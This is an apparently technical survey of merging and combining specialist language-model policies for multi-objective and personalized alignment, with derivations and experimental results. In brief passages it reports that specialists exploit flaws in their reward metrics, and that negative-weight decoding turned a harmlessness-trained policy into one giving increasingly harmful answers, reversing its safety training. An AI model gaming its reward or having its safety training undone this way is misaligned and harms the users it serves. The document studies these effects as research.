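| Combining several models' predictions for each token | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| User's weights in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Bone Soups | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all three. Combining the models' predictions did about as well as rewarded soups, which fits the theory that averaging the parameters of nearby networks approximates averaging their outputs. Prompting covered the largest area for summaries, but its policies followed changes in the user's preference weights less reliably.

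On a question-answering task with T5-large, a smaller model, Bone Soups raised the hypervolume from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality and relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness and relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality and completeness. Scalarized training scored lower than both merging methods, at 0.27, 0.61 and 0.16. But its fronts had only two or three policies, compared with 9 to 11 for the merged ones, and fewer policies cover less area. These scores therefore don't show that merging finds better individual compromises than scalarized training.

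The method depends on the corrected coefficients. When Xie and colleagues trained on mixed rewards but used the user's weights directly as coefficients, the result was worse than rewarded soups for the pair of factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the other two pairs. The choice of mixtures matters less, since eight randomly constructed sets all beat rewarded soups in the three comparisons where the researchers tried them.

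Part of the gain may come from better training rather than better merging. A policy trained only on factuality drifted quickly from its starting model, and the researchers had to stop its training early. Policies trained on mixtures of rewards were more stable and ended up more factual, even though factuality counted for less in their reward. A single reward model makes mistakes that a policy can exploit, and the other reward models can partly correct them. Bone Soups also moves the merged parameters a further 10 to 50 percent away from the starting model, a step that rewarded soups could use too.

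Xie and colleagues tested at most three rewards at a time. They scored the results only with reward models and GPT-4, and didn't ask people whether they preferred the merged policy's answers. *Rewarded soups* also used only automatic judges.

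## When is the averaged policy the best compromise?

An averaged policy can serve a user well without being the best policy that the same training could have produced. Comparing it with scalarized training can't show whether it is the best, because scalarized training isn't always optimal either. The theory shows that averaging is exactly optimal only under narrow conditions. Outside them, it usually falls short of the optimum by an amount that depends on how differently the rewards respond to changes in the network.

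### When the best policy lies on the line

Rame and colleagues prove a version of the claim for quadratic rewards. Call a policy trained on a single reward a specialist, and let θ_i be the parameters of the specialist for reward i. In the simplest case, each reward falls with the square of the distance from its specialist:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i·‖θ − θ_i‖².

The curvature η_i measures how steeply the reward falls. If a user gives the rewards weights μ_i, the derivative of the weighted sum is zero where Σ μ_i·η_i·(θ − θ_i) = 0, so the best policy is

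θ = Σ μ_i·η_i·θ_i / Σ μ_i·η_i.

This is an average of the specialists, with merge coefficients proportional to μ_i·η_i. With two rewards, the best compromise lies on the straight line between the two specialists. If the curvatures are equal, the user's weights are also the right coefficients. If the second reward has four times the curvature of the first, a user who weights them equally needs coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. With curvatures of 1 and 4 and specialists a distance of 1 apart, the user loses 0.40 in weighted reward with those coefficients and 0.625 with coefficients of 0.5 each.

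The line still contains the best policy when a reward is steeper in some directions than in others, as long as both rewards have the same pattern of curvature.

The proof needs two more assumptions. Each reward must be approximately a quadratic function of the parameters, which is reasonable if fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Each specialist must also maximize its own reward, which is only roughly true if developers stop training early.

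### A better policy off the line

The result changes when the two rewards are sensitive to different parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and a policy's losses on the two rewards are

L₁ = x² + 4y² and L₂ = 4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)².

| Policy | (x, y) | Loss on the first reward | Loss on the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Second specialist | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
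| Equal average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best equal compromise | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Averaging helps a great deal, since each specialist loses 5 on the other's reward and the average loses only 1.25 on each. The average also satisfies linear mode connectivity, which allows a loss of up to 2.5 on each reward. But the policy at (0.8, 0.2) scores higher on both rewards. The second reward depends mostly on x, so x should be close to the second specialist's value, and y should be close to the first's. A single merge coefficient can't do both, because it moves x and y together. In this example, every policy on the line between the two specialists, except the specialists, scores lower on both rewards than some policy off the line.

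Rame and colleagues also derive a limit on this loss. Let Δ be what each specialist costs the other side, and M the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any direction. For a user with equal weights, their formula simplifies to

largest loss = (Δ/4)·((M − 1)/(M + 1))².

With Δ = 5 and M = 4, this gives 0.45, which is the gap between 1.25 and 0.80, so the example is the worst case for its curvatures. The loss is at most 3 percent of Δ when M = 2 and 17 percent when M = 10, and it never exceeds 25 percent. In this model, an equal average therefore always avoids at least three-quarters of the loss from using the wrong specialist.

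The formula assumes that the two rewards' curvatures line up along the same axes. It also requires M, which is hard to measure in a network with billions of parameters. One remedy is to give each parameter its own coefficient. Rame and colleagues point to an existing merging method that sets these coefficients from estimates of curvature, but the main obstacle is computing those estimates for large networks.

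The proof doesn't cover users with exactly opposite tastes. It assumes that each reward has a peak, but the negative of such a reward has a trough there and no peak of its own. The experiments suggest that merging gets worse as rewards diverge. In image captioning, scalarized training beat merging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. In image generation, merging did worse after the researchers added a reward that was inversely related to image quality. They expect less favorable results for fully opposed rewards, partly because the specialists would end up farther apart.

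### What the theorem against merging proves

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that averaging is not guaranteed to give every user the best policy, even when every specialist is optimal. Their theorem covers almost all f-divergences, which measure how far a policy has drifted from its reference model and include the KL divergence used in ordinary RLHF. For each divergence covered, they construct a case in which no set of merge coefficients gives the best policy for some user.

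Their example for the KL divergence has three responses and three rewards, each giving 1 point to one response and nothing to the others. The reference model chooses among the responses at random. A small two-layer network gives each response a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each specialist uses a different neuron to give its own response a logit of 1 and the others 0.

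Merging multiplies a specialist's parameters by its coefficient λ in both layers, so its logit becomes λ². For a user with weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the three rewards, the best policy has logits that rise in steps of 1/3, such as 0, 1/3 and 2/3. To produce these logits, the merge coefficients would have to be their square roots, 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to one. Adding the same positive constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the square roots larger.

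The theorem doesn't quantify such a user's loss, but it is easy to calculate in this case. Measured by reward minus drift, the reference model scores 0.333, the best merger 0.366 and the best policy 0.370. The best merger achieves almost nine-tenths of the possible improvement over the reference model. Other cases could be much worse or much better, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that merging works badly in practice.

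If the specialists differ only in their last linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits, which gives exactly the best policy under the KL penalty (see the derivation below). If they differ in earlier layers, averaging the parameters generally doesn't average the logits, because parameters in different layers multiply one another.

Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and one for factuality. They reversed the signs of the attention matrices Q and K in the last two layers of one model. The model only uses the product of the two matrices, so its answers stayed the same, but merging it with the other model worked noticeably worse. The quality of an average therefore depends on how each network represents its behavior as well as on the behavior itself. Fine-tuning from a common model is unlikely to flip signs like this, so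 the test shows only that such a failure is possible.

### Control policies without a pre-trained start

In an appendix to *LEMUR*, Adikari and colleagues report a clear failure of merging. They trained two policies to control a simulated running robot, each on a reward learned from a different simulated teacher. The teachers had similar preferences. Teacher A gave two underlying rewards weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B gave them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

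| Share of teacher B's policy in the average | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

For both teachers, the averages near the middle have returns about a third of those at either side. A conflict between the teachers would make one return rise as the other falls. Here both fall, which suggests that averaging damaged the robot's ability to run.

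The two policies shared their initial parameters, but Adikari and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning them from a pre-trained policy. Rame and colleagues expect connectivity to fail without pre-training, because networks trained from scratch can move far apart even from the same starting point. When they merged simulated locomotion policies that had been fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained network, merging worked. The LEMUR result therefore supports the condition that merging needs a good shared starting point, but it is weak evidence about language models, which nearly always have one.

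LEMUR's own six policies learn from a shared store of experience. During training, the weight each policy gives to each teacher shifts so that the six policies cover the range of useful compromises. On a welfare score that counts the worse-off teacher twice as much as the other, LEMUR's best episodes averaged 4,886, and the best merger in the table would score about 1,840. This comparison favors LEMUR because its score averages only the best episodes from its six policies, while the mergers' returns average all their test episodes.

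### Multiplying probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose combining the specialists' outputs instead of their parameters. As in ordinary RLHF, the ideal policy for reward R_i is

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·R_i(x, y)),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a larger β means a weaker drift penalty. For a user with weights w_i that sum to one, the ideal policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·Σ w_i·R_i(x, y)) ∝ Π π_i(y | x)^(w_i).

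The last step works because the weights sum to one, so the powers of π_base multiply back to π_base. The best policy for any weighting is therefore a weighted product of the specialists' probabilities, and computing it doesn't require the rewards or the reference model.

Suppose one specialist gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the products are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging the probabilities directly would give 0.55 and 0.45, which isn't optimal.

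The derivation needs all the specialists to share a reference model and a value of β. If one specialist trained with twice the β of the others, its reward would count double in the product. Training with a different divergence would also change the formula for the product.

Shi and colleagues call their method multi-objective decoding. There are too many possible responses to list, so the method applies the product one token at a time by adding the specialists' logits in proportion to the user's weights. It then picks the highest-scoring token.

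This shortcut can give different probabilities from the exact formula. Suppose both specialists are equally likely to begin with A or B. After A, one continues with C 90 percent of the time and the other with D 90 percent of the time, but after B they agree completely. The product over whole responses gives A a probability of 37.5 percent, because the specialists disagree about what should follow it, while the token-by-token product gives A 50 percent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce quality.

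They also bound how much imperfect specialists can worsen the combined policy. If every response's log-probability is within ℓ of its ideal value, and no specialist, trained or ideal, is further than C from the reference model in KL divergence, the combined policy falls short of the best by at most 2·e^C·ℓ. This is reassuring only when the specialists stay close to the reference model, since 2·e^C is already about 297 at C = 5.

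The main disadvantage is that every specialist has to run for every token. Three separate 7-billion-parameter models take up 42 gigabytes in total at two bytes per parameter, compared with 14 for a merged policy, and need about three times the computation. Storing the specialists as low-rank adapters on one model saves most of the memory but not the computation. An advantage of running the models separately is that they only need a common tokenizer, so developers can combine networks of different sizes, which isn't possible with parameter averaging.

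### Does multiplying give better answers?

Shi and colleagues compared the two methods using three Llama 2 specialists, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The reward models used to train the specialists also scored the answers. The table shows the weighted sum of the scores for six of the ten mixed weightings. The last column shows the weighted sum for the best specialist alone, calculated from the specialists' published scores.

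| Weights on helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | Merging | Multi-objective decoding | Best specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.35 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Equal | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.37 |

Multi-objective decoding did better than merging at seven of the ten weightings. Helpfulness had the largest weight in two of the three where merging did better. The paper's headline improvement of 12.8 percent is the relative increase from 0.39 to 0.44 at equal weights.

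A single specialist beat both methods at all ten weightings. At equal weights, the humor specialist alone scored 0.66. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the derivation maximizes reward minus drift, and the specialists may have drifted further from the reference model than the combinations did. Shi and colleagues couldn't measure their method's drift because it picks the top token each time, which doesn't produce a distribution to compare with the reference model's. But a user who cared only about the weighted sum of these scores would have had no reason to combine the policies.

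Merging also failed the connectivity test here. Choosing one of the three specialists at random for each prompt would score 0.32 on helpfulness, 0.31 on harmlessness and 0.60 on humor. Merging them with equal weights scored 0.49, 0.22 and 0.46, which is worse than the random choice on harmlessness and humor.

The same happened with three Mistral-7B specialists that learned from comparisons of helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The merged policy scored 39.5 for complexity and 41.9 for verbosity, lower than all three specialists on both. Multi-objective decoding scored 41.3 and 45.6, higher than all three. Shi and colleagues had stopped training early to test the methods on imperfect specialists. Starting from the same pre-trained model therefore doesn't guarantee connectivity, although this test used only about 200 prompts.

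Merging also failed sooner than multi-objective decoding outside the line segment, where one weight is negative. Shi and colleagues used negative weights to turn a policy trained for harmlessness into a harmful one. Merging still produced readable text with coefficients of 2 and −1, but from 3 and −2 onward it only repeated one word. Bone Soups sometimes needs coefficients this large, though its specialists are trained differently. Multi-objective decoding stayed fluent at 5 and −4 and gave increasingly harmful answers, so anyone who can set negative weights can reverse the effect of a policy's safety training.

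Multiplying doesn't consistently outperform merging across studies. When Xie and colleagues compared rewarded soups with combining models' predictions token by token, the two covered nearly the same area. Neither study asked people to judge the answers. On this evidence, multiplying is often somewhat better, but the gain may not justify running several models for every user.

### A weighted sum may not describe what users want

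A user might still prefer the merged policy to the humor specialist, which scored −0.11 on helpfulness. Anyone who needs reasonably helpful answers would reject that specialist, however funny it is. A weighted sum can't directly express this minimum standard for helpfulness, because enough humor can make up for any lack of help.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses such minimum standards in a training method that maximizes one objective while keeping each of the others above a floor. A safety floor of 0.6, for instance, means that the policy's answers must be preferred on safety to those of a comparison policy at least 60 percent of the time. A floor is easier to interpret than a weight. The paper questions what a user could mean by weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe".

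In a toy problem with two rewards and a known Pareto front, policies trained on one reward or on a weighted sum of both missed large parts of the front. Policies trained to maximize one reward while keeping the other above a minimum came close to the front.

Floors and weights are more closely related than this result suggests. During training, the method raises an objective's weight when the policy scores below that objective's floor and lowers it when the policy scores above. The solution has the same exponential form as a policy trained on a weighted sum of the objectives. If the policy is flexible enough, setting floors is therefore a way to find suitable weights, which could then be a starting point for merging or multiplying.

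### One policy that takes the weights as input

A weight-conditioned policy takes the user's weights as input along with the prompt. During training it receives many weightings, and each answer is rewarded according to the weighting the policy received, so a single network learns to serve all of them. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts this information in the prompt. PARM (2025) also trains a single policy that takes the user's preferences as input.

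A weight-conditioned policy isn't confined to the line between two specialists. In the two-parameter example, it could learn to behave like the policy at (0.8, 0.2) for a user with equal weights, which no merger of the specialists can do. It also needs only one network to answer. But Shi and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to respond sensibly to weightings that were rare or absent in training. They didn't include one in their experiments.

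Xie and colleagues found that putting the weights in the prompt beat rewarded soups on summaries but not on the assistant tasks, and that the prompted model's answers followed changes in the weights less reliably. A larger area on average doesn't help a user who moves a slider toward concision and gets longer answers. In Jang and colleagues' test, where the prompt stated preferences in words rather than numbers, people liked a single prompted policy about as much as merging. Neither approach is clearly better, and current models follow detailed instructions far better than the 7-billion-parameter models in these two comparisons.

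## How does a person's feedback become a personalized answer?

A user head scores answers but can't write them, and a merged policy needs merge coefficients before it can write a personalized answer. A developer can use the user head to choose among several finished answers, merge specialist models according to the user's weights, or train a policy on the user's personal reward.

### Three routes and their costs

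In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers, the user's head scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose three answers score (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) on concision and detail. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) gets the first, and a user with equal weights gets the second. This method needs no policy training, but the head can choose only from the answers the policy writes. If one answer in twenty suits an unusual user, eight samples include a suitable one 34 percent of the time, and 64 samples do so 96 percent.

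Shenfeld and colleagues used this method for simulated users, then tested PReF on 28 volunteers using the basis functions from that simulation. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a personalized one. They preferred the personalized answer 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. Nobody saw answers personalized for someone else, so part of this preference may come from qualities that everyone likes.

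Bose and colleagues suggest training one specialist policy per basis function and merging these policies using the user's weights. The choice of basis matters more here than it does for predicting rewards, because two equivalent bases give every user the same rewards but produce different specialists, which can lead to different merged policies. A learned basis function also needn't match any real person's taste, and a policy trained on it alone may write badly.

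Training the language model on a personal reward takes a separate run for each user. A variant that needs less compute skips the reward model and applies DPO directly to the user's own comparisons.

| Route | Policy training runs | Stored for everyone | Stored per user | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N samples | None | One policy and the reward model | K weights | N answers written and scored |
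| Merging K specialists | K in total | One base model and K adapters | K coefficients | One answer written |
| Training on the personal reward | One per user | One base model | One adapter | One answer written |

The method that needs the least compute depends on the number of users and how many requests each one makes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, trained each specialist for 100 steps with 128 generated answers per step, or 12,800 answers. Choosing the best of eight samples requires seven extra answers per request. Counting only generated text, a personal training run of the same length uses less compute than best-of-eight sampling after about 1,830 requests. Training a library of 29 specialists takes as much compute as 29 personal runs, so merging uses less than personal training from the 30th user onward.

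### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

Shen and colleagues propose Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) to obtain the coefficients from a person's choices. It uses L rewards that the developer defines in advance, with one specialist for each, so it doesn't need other users' comparisons. For a new user, it works as follows:

1. Standardize each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on separate data, then score both responses in every comparison.
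2. Subtract one response's scores from the other's and divide by the largest absolute difference. Differences of (0.2, −0.1) and (2, −1) both become d = (1, −0.5), so a narrow gap counts as much as a wide one.
3. Model the probability of choosing the first response as σ(w·d/τ). The weights w are non-negative and sum to one, and the temperature τ is lower for people who choose more consistently.
4. Combine the likelihood of all the choices with a prior, which gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible weights.
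5. Average the weights over the posterior and use the result as the merge coefficients.

The prior treats all rewards alike, so each has an average weight of 1/L before any feedback, and BPM starts from the uniform merge. This starting point depends on which rewards the developer lists. Ten of the 29 rewards for radiology summaries measure similarity to a reference text, so similarity gets about a third of the total initial weight.

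Every weight vector in the posterior is non-negative and sums to one, so their mean is a valid set of coefficients. The mean also has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate of the weights. The reward is linear in the weights, so an answer's expected reward under the posterior equals its reward at the mean weights. This is a stronger reason to use the mean when picking among samples or training a personal policy, but it doesn't apply to merging, because a merged policy's output isn't linear in its coefficients.

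The experiments covered radiology summaries, image captions and short stories, with 29, 21 and 16 specialists respectively, built on models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Language models played six or seven personas per task, such as a ward clinician who dislikes omissions and an emergency doctor who wants the urgent finding first. For each persona, the same model with the same description both supplied the feedback and judged the results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judge preferred BPM to each alternative after 100 or 500 comparisons. A value below 50 means the alternative did better.

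| Alternative | Summaries, 100 | Summaries, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Base model | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
| Best of eight samples | 82.5 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 67.1 |
| Weights guessed from the persona's description | 59.6 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
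| Principles inferred from the choices, in the prompt | 74.4 | 88.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| Maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Signed coefficients | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| DPO for each persona | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The choices contain useful information about the coefficients, since BPM beat the uniform merge everywhere. But the uniform merge is a weak baseline. On summaries, BPM beat it more often than it beat the untrained base model, which suggests that averaging all 29 specialists made the answers worse. The best-of-eight method drew its samples from the uniform merge, so its poor results don't show how well a user head would do with samples from a good policy.

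Maximum likelihood, which fits the same choice model without the prior, beat BPM in all six tests. The prior seems to reduce quality by keeping BPM's coefficients close to uniform. BPM's coefficients are more stable, though. Across different sets of 100 comparisons on summaries, they differed by an average total of 0.47, compared with 0.81 for maximum likelihood. But stability has little value on its own, because the coefficients of a uniform merge never change.

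The posterior also contains less information about a user than its accuracy suggests. In simulations that followed BPM's assumptions, its 90 percent intervals contained the true values 88.9 percent of the time after ten comparisons. Intervals from the prior alone did so 89.8 percent of the time and were slightly narrower. Ten comparisons can provide information about at most ten of the 28 independent directions among the 29 weights, so estimates in the remaining directions depend on the prior.

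The win rates exclude ties and cases where the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. On summaries with 500 comparisons, 35 percent of the verdicts between BPM and the uniform merge changed this way. Counting these and ties as half a win lowers BPM's win rate from 88.4 to 74.0 percent. Win rates also depend on the judge. On one set of feedback, BPM's win rate against DPO on summaries rose from 55 to 83 percent with a different judge.

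In the only human test, one author chose captions first as the editor of a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor. When judged by the description of its own editor, each resulting model beat the other in at least 94 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. The author was following instructions, so this shows that BPM can learn from a human's choices but not that it captures anyone's own taste.

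### Are a person's weights the right coefficients?

Even with perfect knowledge of a user's weights w*, BPM finds the best merge only if those weights are also the best coefficients. Shen and colleagues call this the preference–merge correspondence assumption:

w* ∈ argmax_λ E[w* · r(x, y)], where the policy merged with coefficients λ writes y.

Rame and colleagues' Pareto-front result is weaker. It guarantees only that suitable coefficients exist, and these can differ from the user's weights when the rewards have different curvatures.

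Changing a reward's units is enough to break the correspondence between a user's weights and the best coefficients for merging the specialists. Suppose a user weights clarity and humor equally, and a developer then measures humor on a scale with ten times as many points. Each point of humor now matters a tenth as much, so the same taste has weights of 0.91 and 0.09. But the specialists, and therefore the best coefficients, can stay the same. Shen and colleagues' training method, for example, rescales the rewards in each batch and has no drift penalty, so multiplying a reward by ten has no effect on training. Standardizing the rewards gives them consistent units, but there is no reason to expect the weights and coefficients to agree in those units.

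Training strength causes a similar problem. Suppose the best policy for this user adds half of each specialist's change to the base model. If the developer trains the humor specialist for longer and its change doubles in size, its coefficient should fall to 0.25 while the other specialist's stays at 0.5. The remaining 0.25 must go to the unchanged base model, which isn't one of the policies that BPM averages.

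Shen and colleagues tested direct weighting on captions. They used half of the inputs to score the 21 specialists, the uniform merge and 20 random merges on each persona's fitted reward, then compared the highest scorer with BPM on the other half. The highest scorer was always a single specialist, and it beat BPM on the fitted reward in 125 of 126 cases. A specialist is also a merge, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest 0, so the assumption fails here if the fitted weights are the true ones.

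A higher fitted reward doesn't guarantee better answers. On summaries, Shen and colleagues had the personas judge policies selected in a similar way. BPM's win rate against the uniform merge was 53.5 percentage points higher than that of the selected policies with 100 comparisons, and 21.8 points higher with 500. A specialist model can exploit flaws in the metric it was trained on, and averaging may limit the damage. Violating the correspondence assumption can therefore be harmless, or even helpful, when the reward poorly describes what someone wants.

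Choosing the coefficients by validation, as in rewarded soups, avoids the assumption. But with 29 rewards and coefficients that vary in steps of 0.1, there are about 473 million candidates, so a developer could test only a tiny sample. Scoring the candidates with the fitted reward also repeats that reward's mistakes. Asking the user instead takes too many answers, because measuring one candidate's win rate to within 5 percentage points requires about 385 comparisons. Learning the relation between weights and coefficients once, using many artificial users, would be more practical. Everyone could share that relation, because it depends on the specialists rather than on the person.

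Training on the personal reward doesn't need the assumption either. Shen and colleagues trained new summary policies on the weights they had inferred for the ward clinician and the emergency doctor. These personas preferred their own policy to one trained on equal weights in 98 and 85 percent of decided comparisons, respectively. Against the BPM merge, the figures were 59 and 49 percent. Neither differs clearly from 50, so the extra training run brought no measurable benefit over merging for these two personas. The 59 percent appears to rest on about 22 decided comparisons, judging by its wide interval.

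### When a user weight is negative

PReF's user weights can be negative, which works when a head scores finished answers. But merge coefficients that must be non-negative and sum to one can't represent that dislike. A softmax turns any weights into valid coefficients but distorts them. For example, weights of (1, −1) become (0.88, 0.12), so the merge still includes some of the policy the user dislikes. Doubling both weights changes the coefficients to (0.98, 0.02), although the user would rank all answers as before. BPM beat a baseline of this kind in all six tests.

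A developer can also train a specialist for the opposite quality, at the cost of another run, or subtract the unwanted specialist's change from the base model:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λ_k(θ_k − θ₀), with Σ|λ_k| ≤ 1.

The signed method in the table does this. It beat BPM in five of the six tests and tied in the sixth, and it still did better when BPM used the same merging operation. Negative coefficients may not explain the whole difference, because the signed method also has no prior and can stay closer to the base model. With low-rank adapters, subtraction must be applied to the complete update BA, because multiplying both factors by −1 gives (−B)(−A) = BA, which adds the specialist instead.

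Shen and colleagues adapted this method from Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, who learn signed coefficients from a user's feedback while the system is in use. Chow and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a combination of the specialists' outputs can fall short of the user's best policy. The limit has three parts:

- the mismatch between the user's reward weights and the relative sizes of the coefficients, ignoring their signs;
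- a penalty for every negative coefficient;
- the part of the ideal policy's logits that the combination fails to reproduce.

If the best coefficients equal the user's weights, the first two parts are zero, which gives direct weighting some theoretical support. But the proof assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. It also assumes that the user's weights are non-negative, so it doesn't cover a person who dislikes one of the qualities. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that the limit can stay above zero even when the combination reproduces the ideal logits exactly.

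### Stated and inferred preferences

Declared options, as in *Personalized Soups*, work immediately, and users can see and correct them. But choosing an option doesn't show how much friendliness someone would give up for a shorter answer, and the options cover only the qualities the designers thought to list. Comparisons between answers can reveal such trade-offs, though only between qualities that the rewards measure.

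BPM's results favor inferred preferences. In the table, a language model read each persona's description and divided 100 points among the rewards, and the resulting merges lost to BPM in all six tests. However, no person set these weights, so the comparison tests the language model's guesses. Written preferences did better when they were put in the prompt, where principles that a language model had inferred from 100 choices beat BPM on stories and roughly matched it on captions.

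Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9 percent of the time, while PReF's answers did so 76.7 percent of the time with five comparisons and 80.2 percent with ten. But simulated participants supplied the comparisons, and a language model judged the answers. PReF could therefore learn patterns specific to the simulation directly, while the instructions described what the real people wanted. To find out whether comparisons or instructions serve people better, researchers would have to let the people who wrote the instructions judge the answers.

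## Whose preferences count when the shared part is learned or one answer must serve many?

Personal parameters let two people get different answers, but the parameters they share are still learned from everyone's choices. Developers therefore decide how much each person counts, often without discussing it. The decision is harder to overlook when one answer must serve a whole group.

### How much each person counts in training

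Suppose user A chose a short answer over a long one in all 90 of their comparisons, and user B chose the long one in all 10 of theirs. If a single shared reward has to fit both users and every comparison counts equally, the loss is

90·ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 10·ln(1 + e^g),

where g is the short answer's score minus the long one's. The loss is lowest at g = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the model predicts that anyone will choose the short answer 90 percent of the time. LoRe divides each user's loss by that user's number of comparisons. A and B then count equally, and the best gap is 0.

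Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, weights users in proportion to their data. Each user also has a personal deviation from the common reward, but this may not solve B's problem. The method averages the loss over comparisons and the penalty on deviations over users, so the penalty is nine times as strong for B as for A, relative to the loss on each user's own comparisons. The table shows the resulting gaps in this example for a penalty strength of 0.1 on the deviations and no penalty on the common reward. A positive gap favors the short answer.

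| | Every comparison counts equally | Every person counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 2.2 | 0 |
| A's personalized reward | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| B's personalized reward | 1.0 | −1.2 |

When every comparison has equal weight, the personalized model gives B a 73 percent chance of picking the short answer, even though B picked the long one all ten times. A penalty below about 0.035 would rank the answers correctly for B. Pulling an estimate toward the average makes sense when there is little data, but here the average mostly reflects A's taste.

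Counting people equally also has a drawback. Each of B's comparisons then weighs nine times as much as one of A's, and the shared estimate is only about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted comparisons. Even if B answered carelessly and A carefully, B's ten answers would have as much influence as A's 90.

Neither rule makes the crowd representative, because both apply only to the people in the training data. Park and colleagues, in their experiment on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries, gave five annotators equal influence by sampling 5,373 comparisons from each. These were the five most prolific annotators, and everyone else had no influence. Evaluation can also give people unequal weight. In Eldagla and colleagues' data, each PRISM participant had between 8 and 32 test pairs, so if accuracy is the share of all pairs predicted correctly, some people count four times as much as others.

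### Tastes that the basis leaves out

A small reward basis can represent only a few differences between people, and training keeps those that explain the most choices. Suppose 90 users differ only in whether they like or dislike brevity, and 10 care only about humor. If the basis has only one function, a least-squares fit keeps brevity when 90 is larger than 10·s², where s is the strength of the humor preference relative to the brevity preference. For the fit to keep humor instead, the ten users would need to care more than three times as strongly. If comparisons rather than people count equally, the fit would also keep humor if the ten cared just as strongly as the others but each supplied more than nine times as many comparisons.

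Once the only shared feature represents brevity, no user weight can express a liking for humor. This differs from the lack of user diversity discussed earlier, because here the training data does contain information about humor.

LoRe's constraint on the weights can also exclude people. Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with their own method, which allows negative weights, on 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51 percent of choices and their method predicted 89 percent. With a second function, LoRe also reached 89 percent. A developer who limits LoRe to few functions therefore needs to ensure that they can represent both sides of a disagreement.

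Average accuracy is a poor guide to how many functions a basis needs, because a large gain for a few users raises the average only slightly. Eldagla and colleagues found that random initialization alone changed validation accuracy by about 3 points, so they compared configurations that started from the same initial values. Even with that control, a small rise in the average would be easy to dismiss. Reporting accuracy for each user, or for the worst-served tenth of users, would make the gain easier to see.

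Grouping users has the same problem. Park and colleagues also propose training one reward per cluster and assigning each user to the cluster that best predicts their choices. Someone with a rare taste is then assigned to the closest cluster, even if it fits them poorly. The paper's error bound includes the average mismatch between users and their clusters, so a severe mismatch for a few people barely changes it. Using more clusters reduces the mismatch but leaves less data for each.

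### What a newcomer gets

Before a new user has made any comparisons, the system needs a default. Each method draws it from a different source:

- **The population direction.** In Reward Basis Decomposition, newcomers get the common reward, which reflects prolific users most.
- **A learned starting point.** Meta Reward Modeling starts newcomers from weights that adapted well to earlier users, and its training gives extra influence to users whose choices were hard to predict.
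- **A uniform merge.** Bayesian Pairwise Merging starts with equal coefficients for all specialist policies, so the developer's list of rewards determines the default.
- **Zero weights.** PReF's penalty makes a newcomer indifferent between all answers. In practice this person gets the general model's usual answers, which an earlier crowd shaped.

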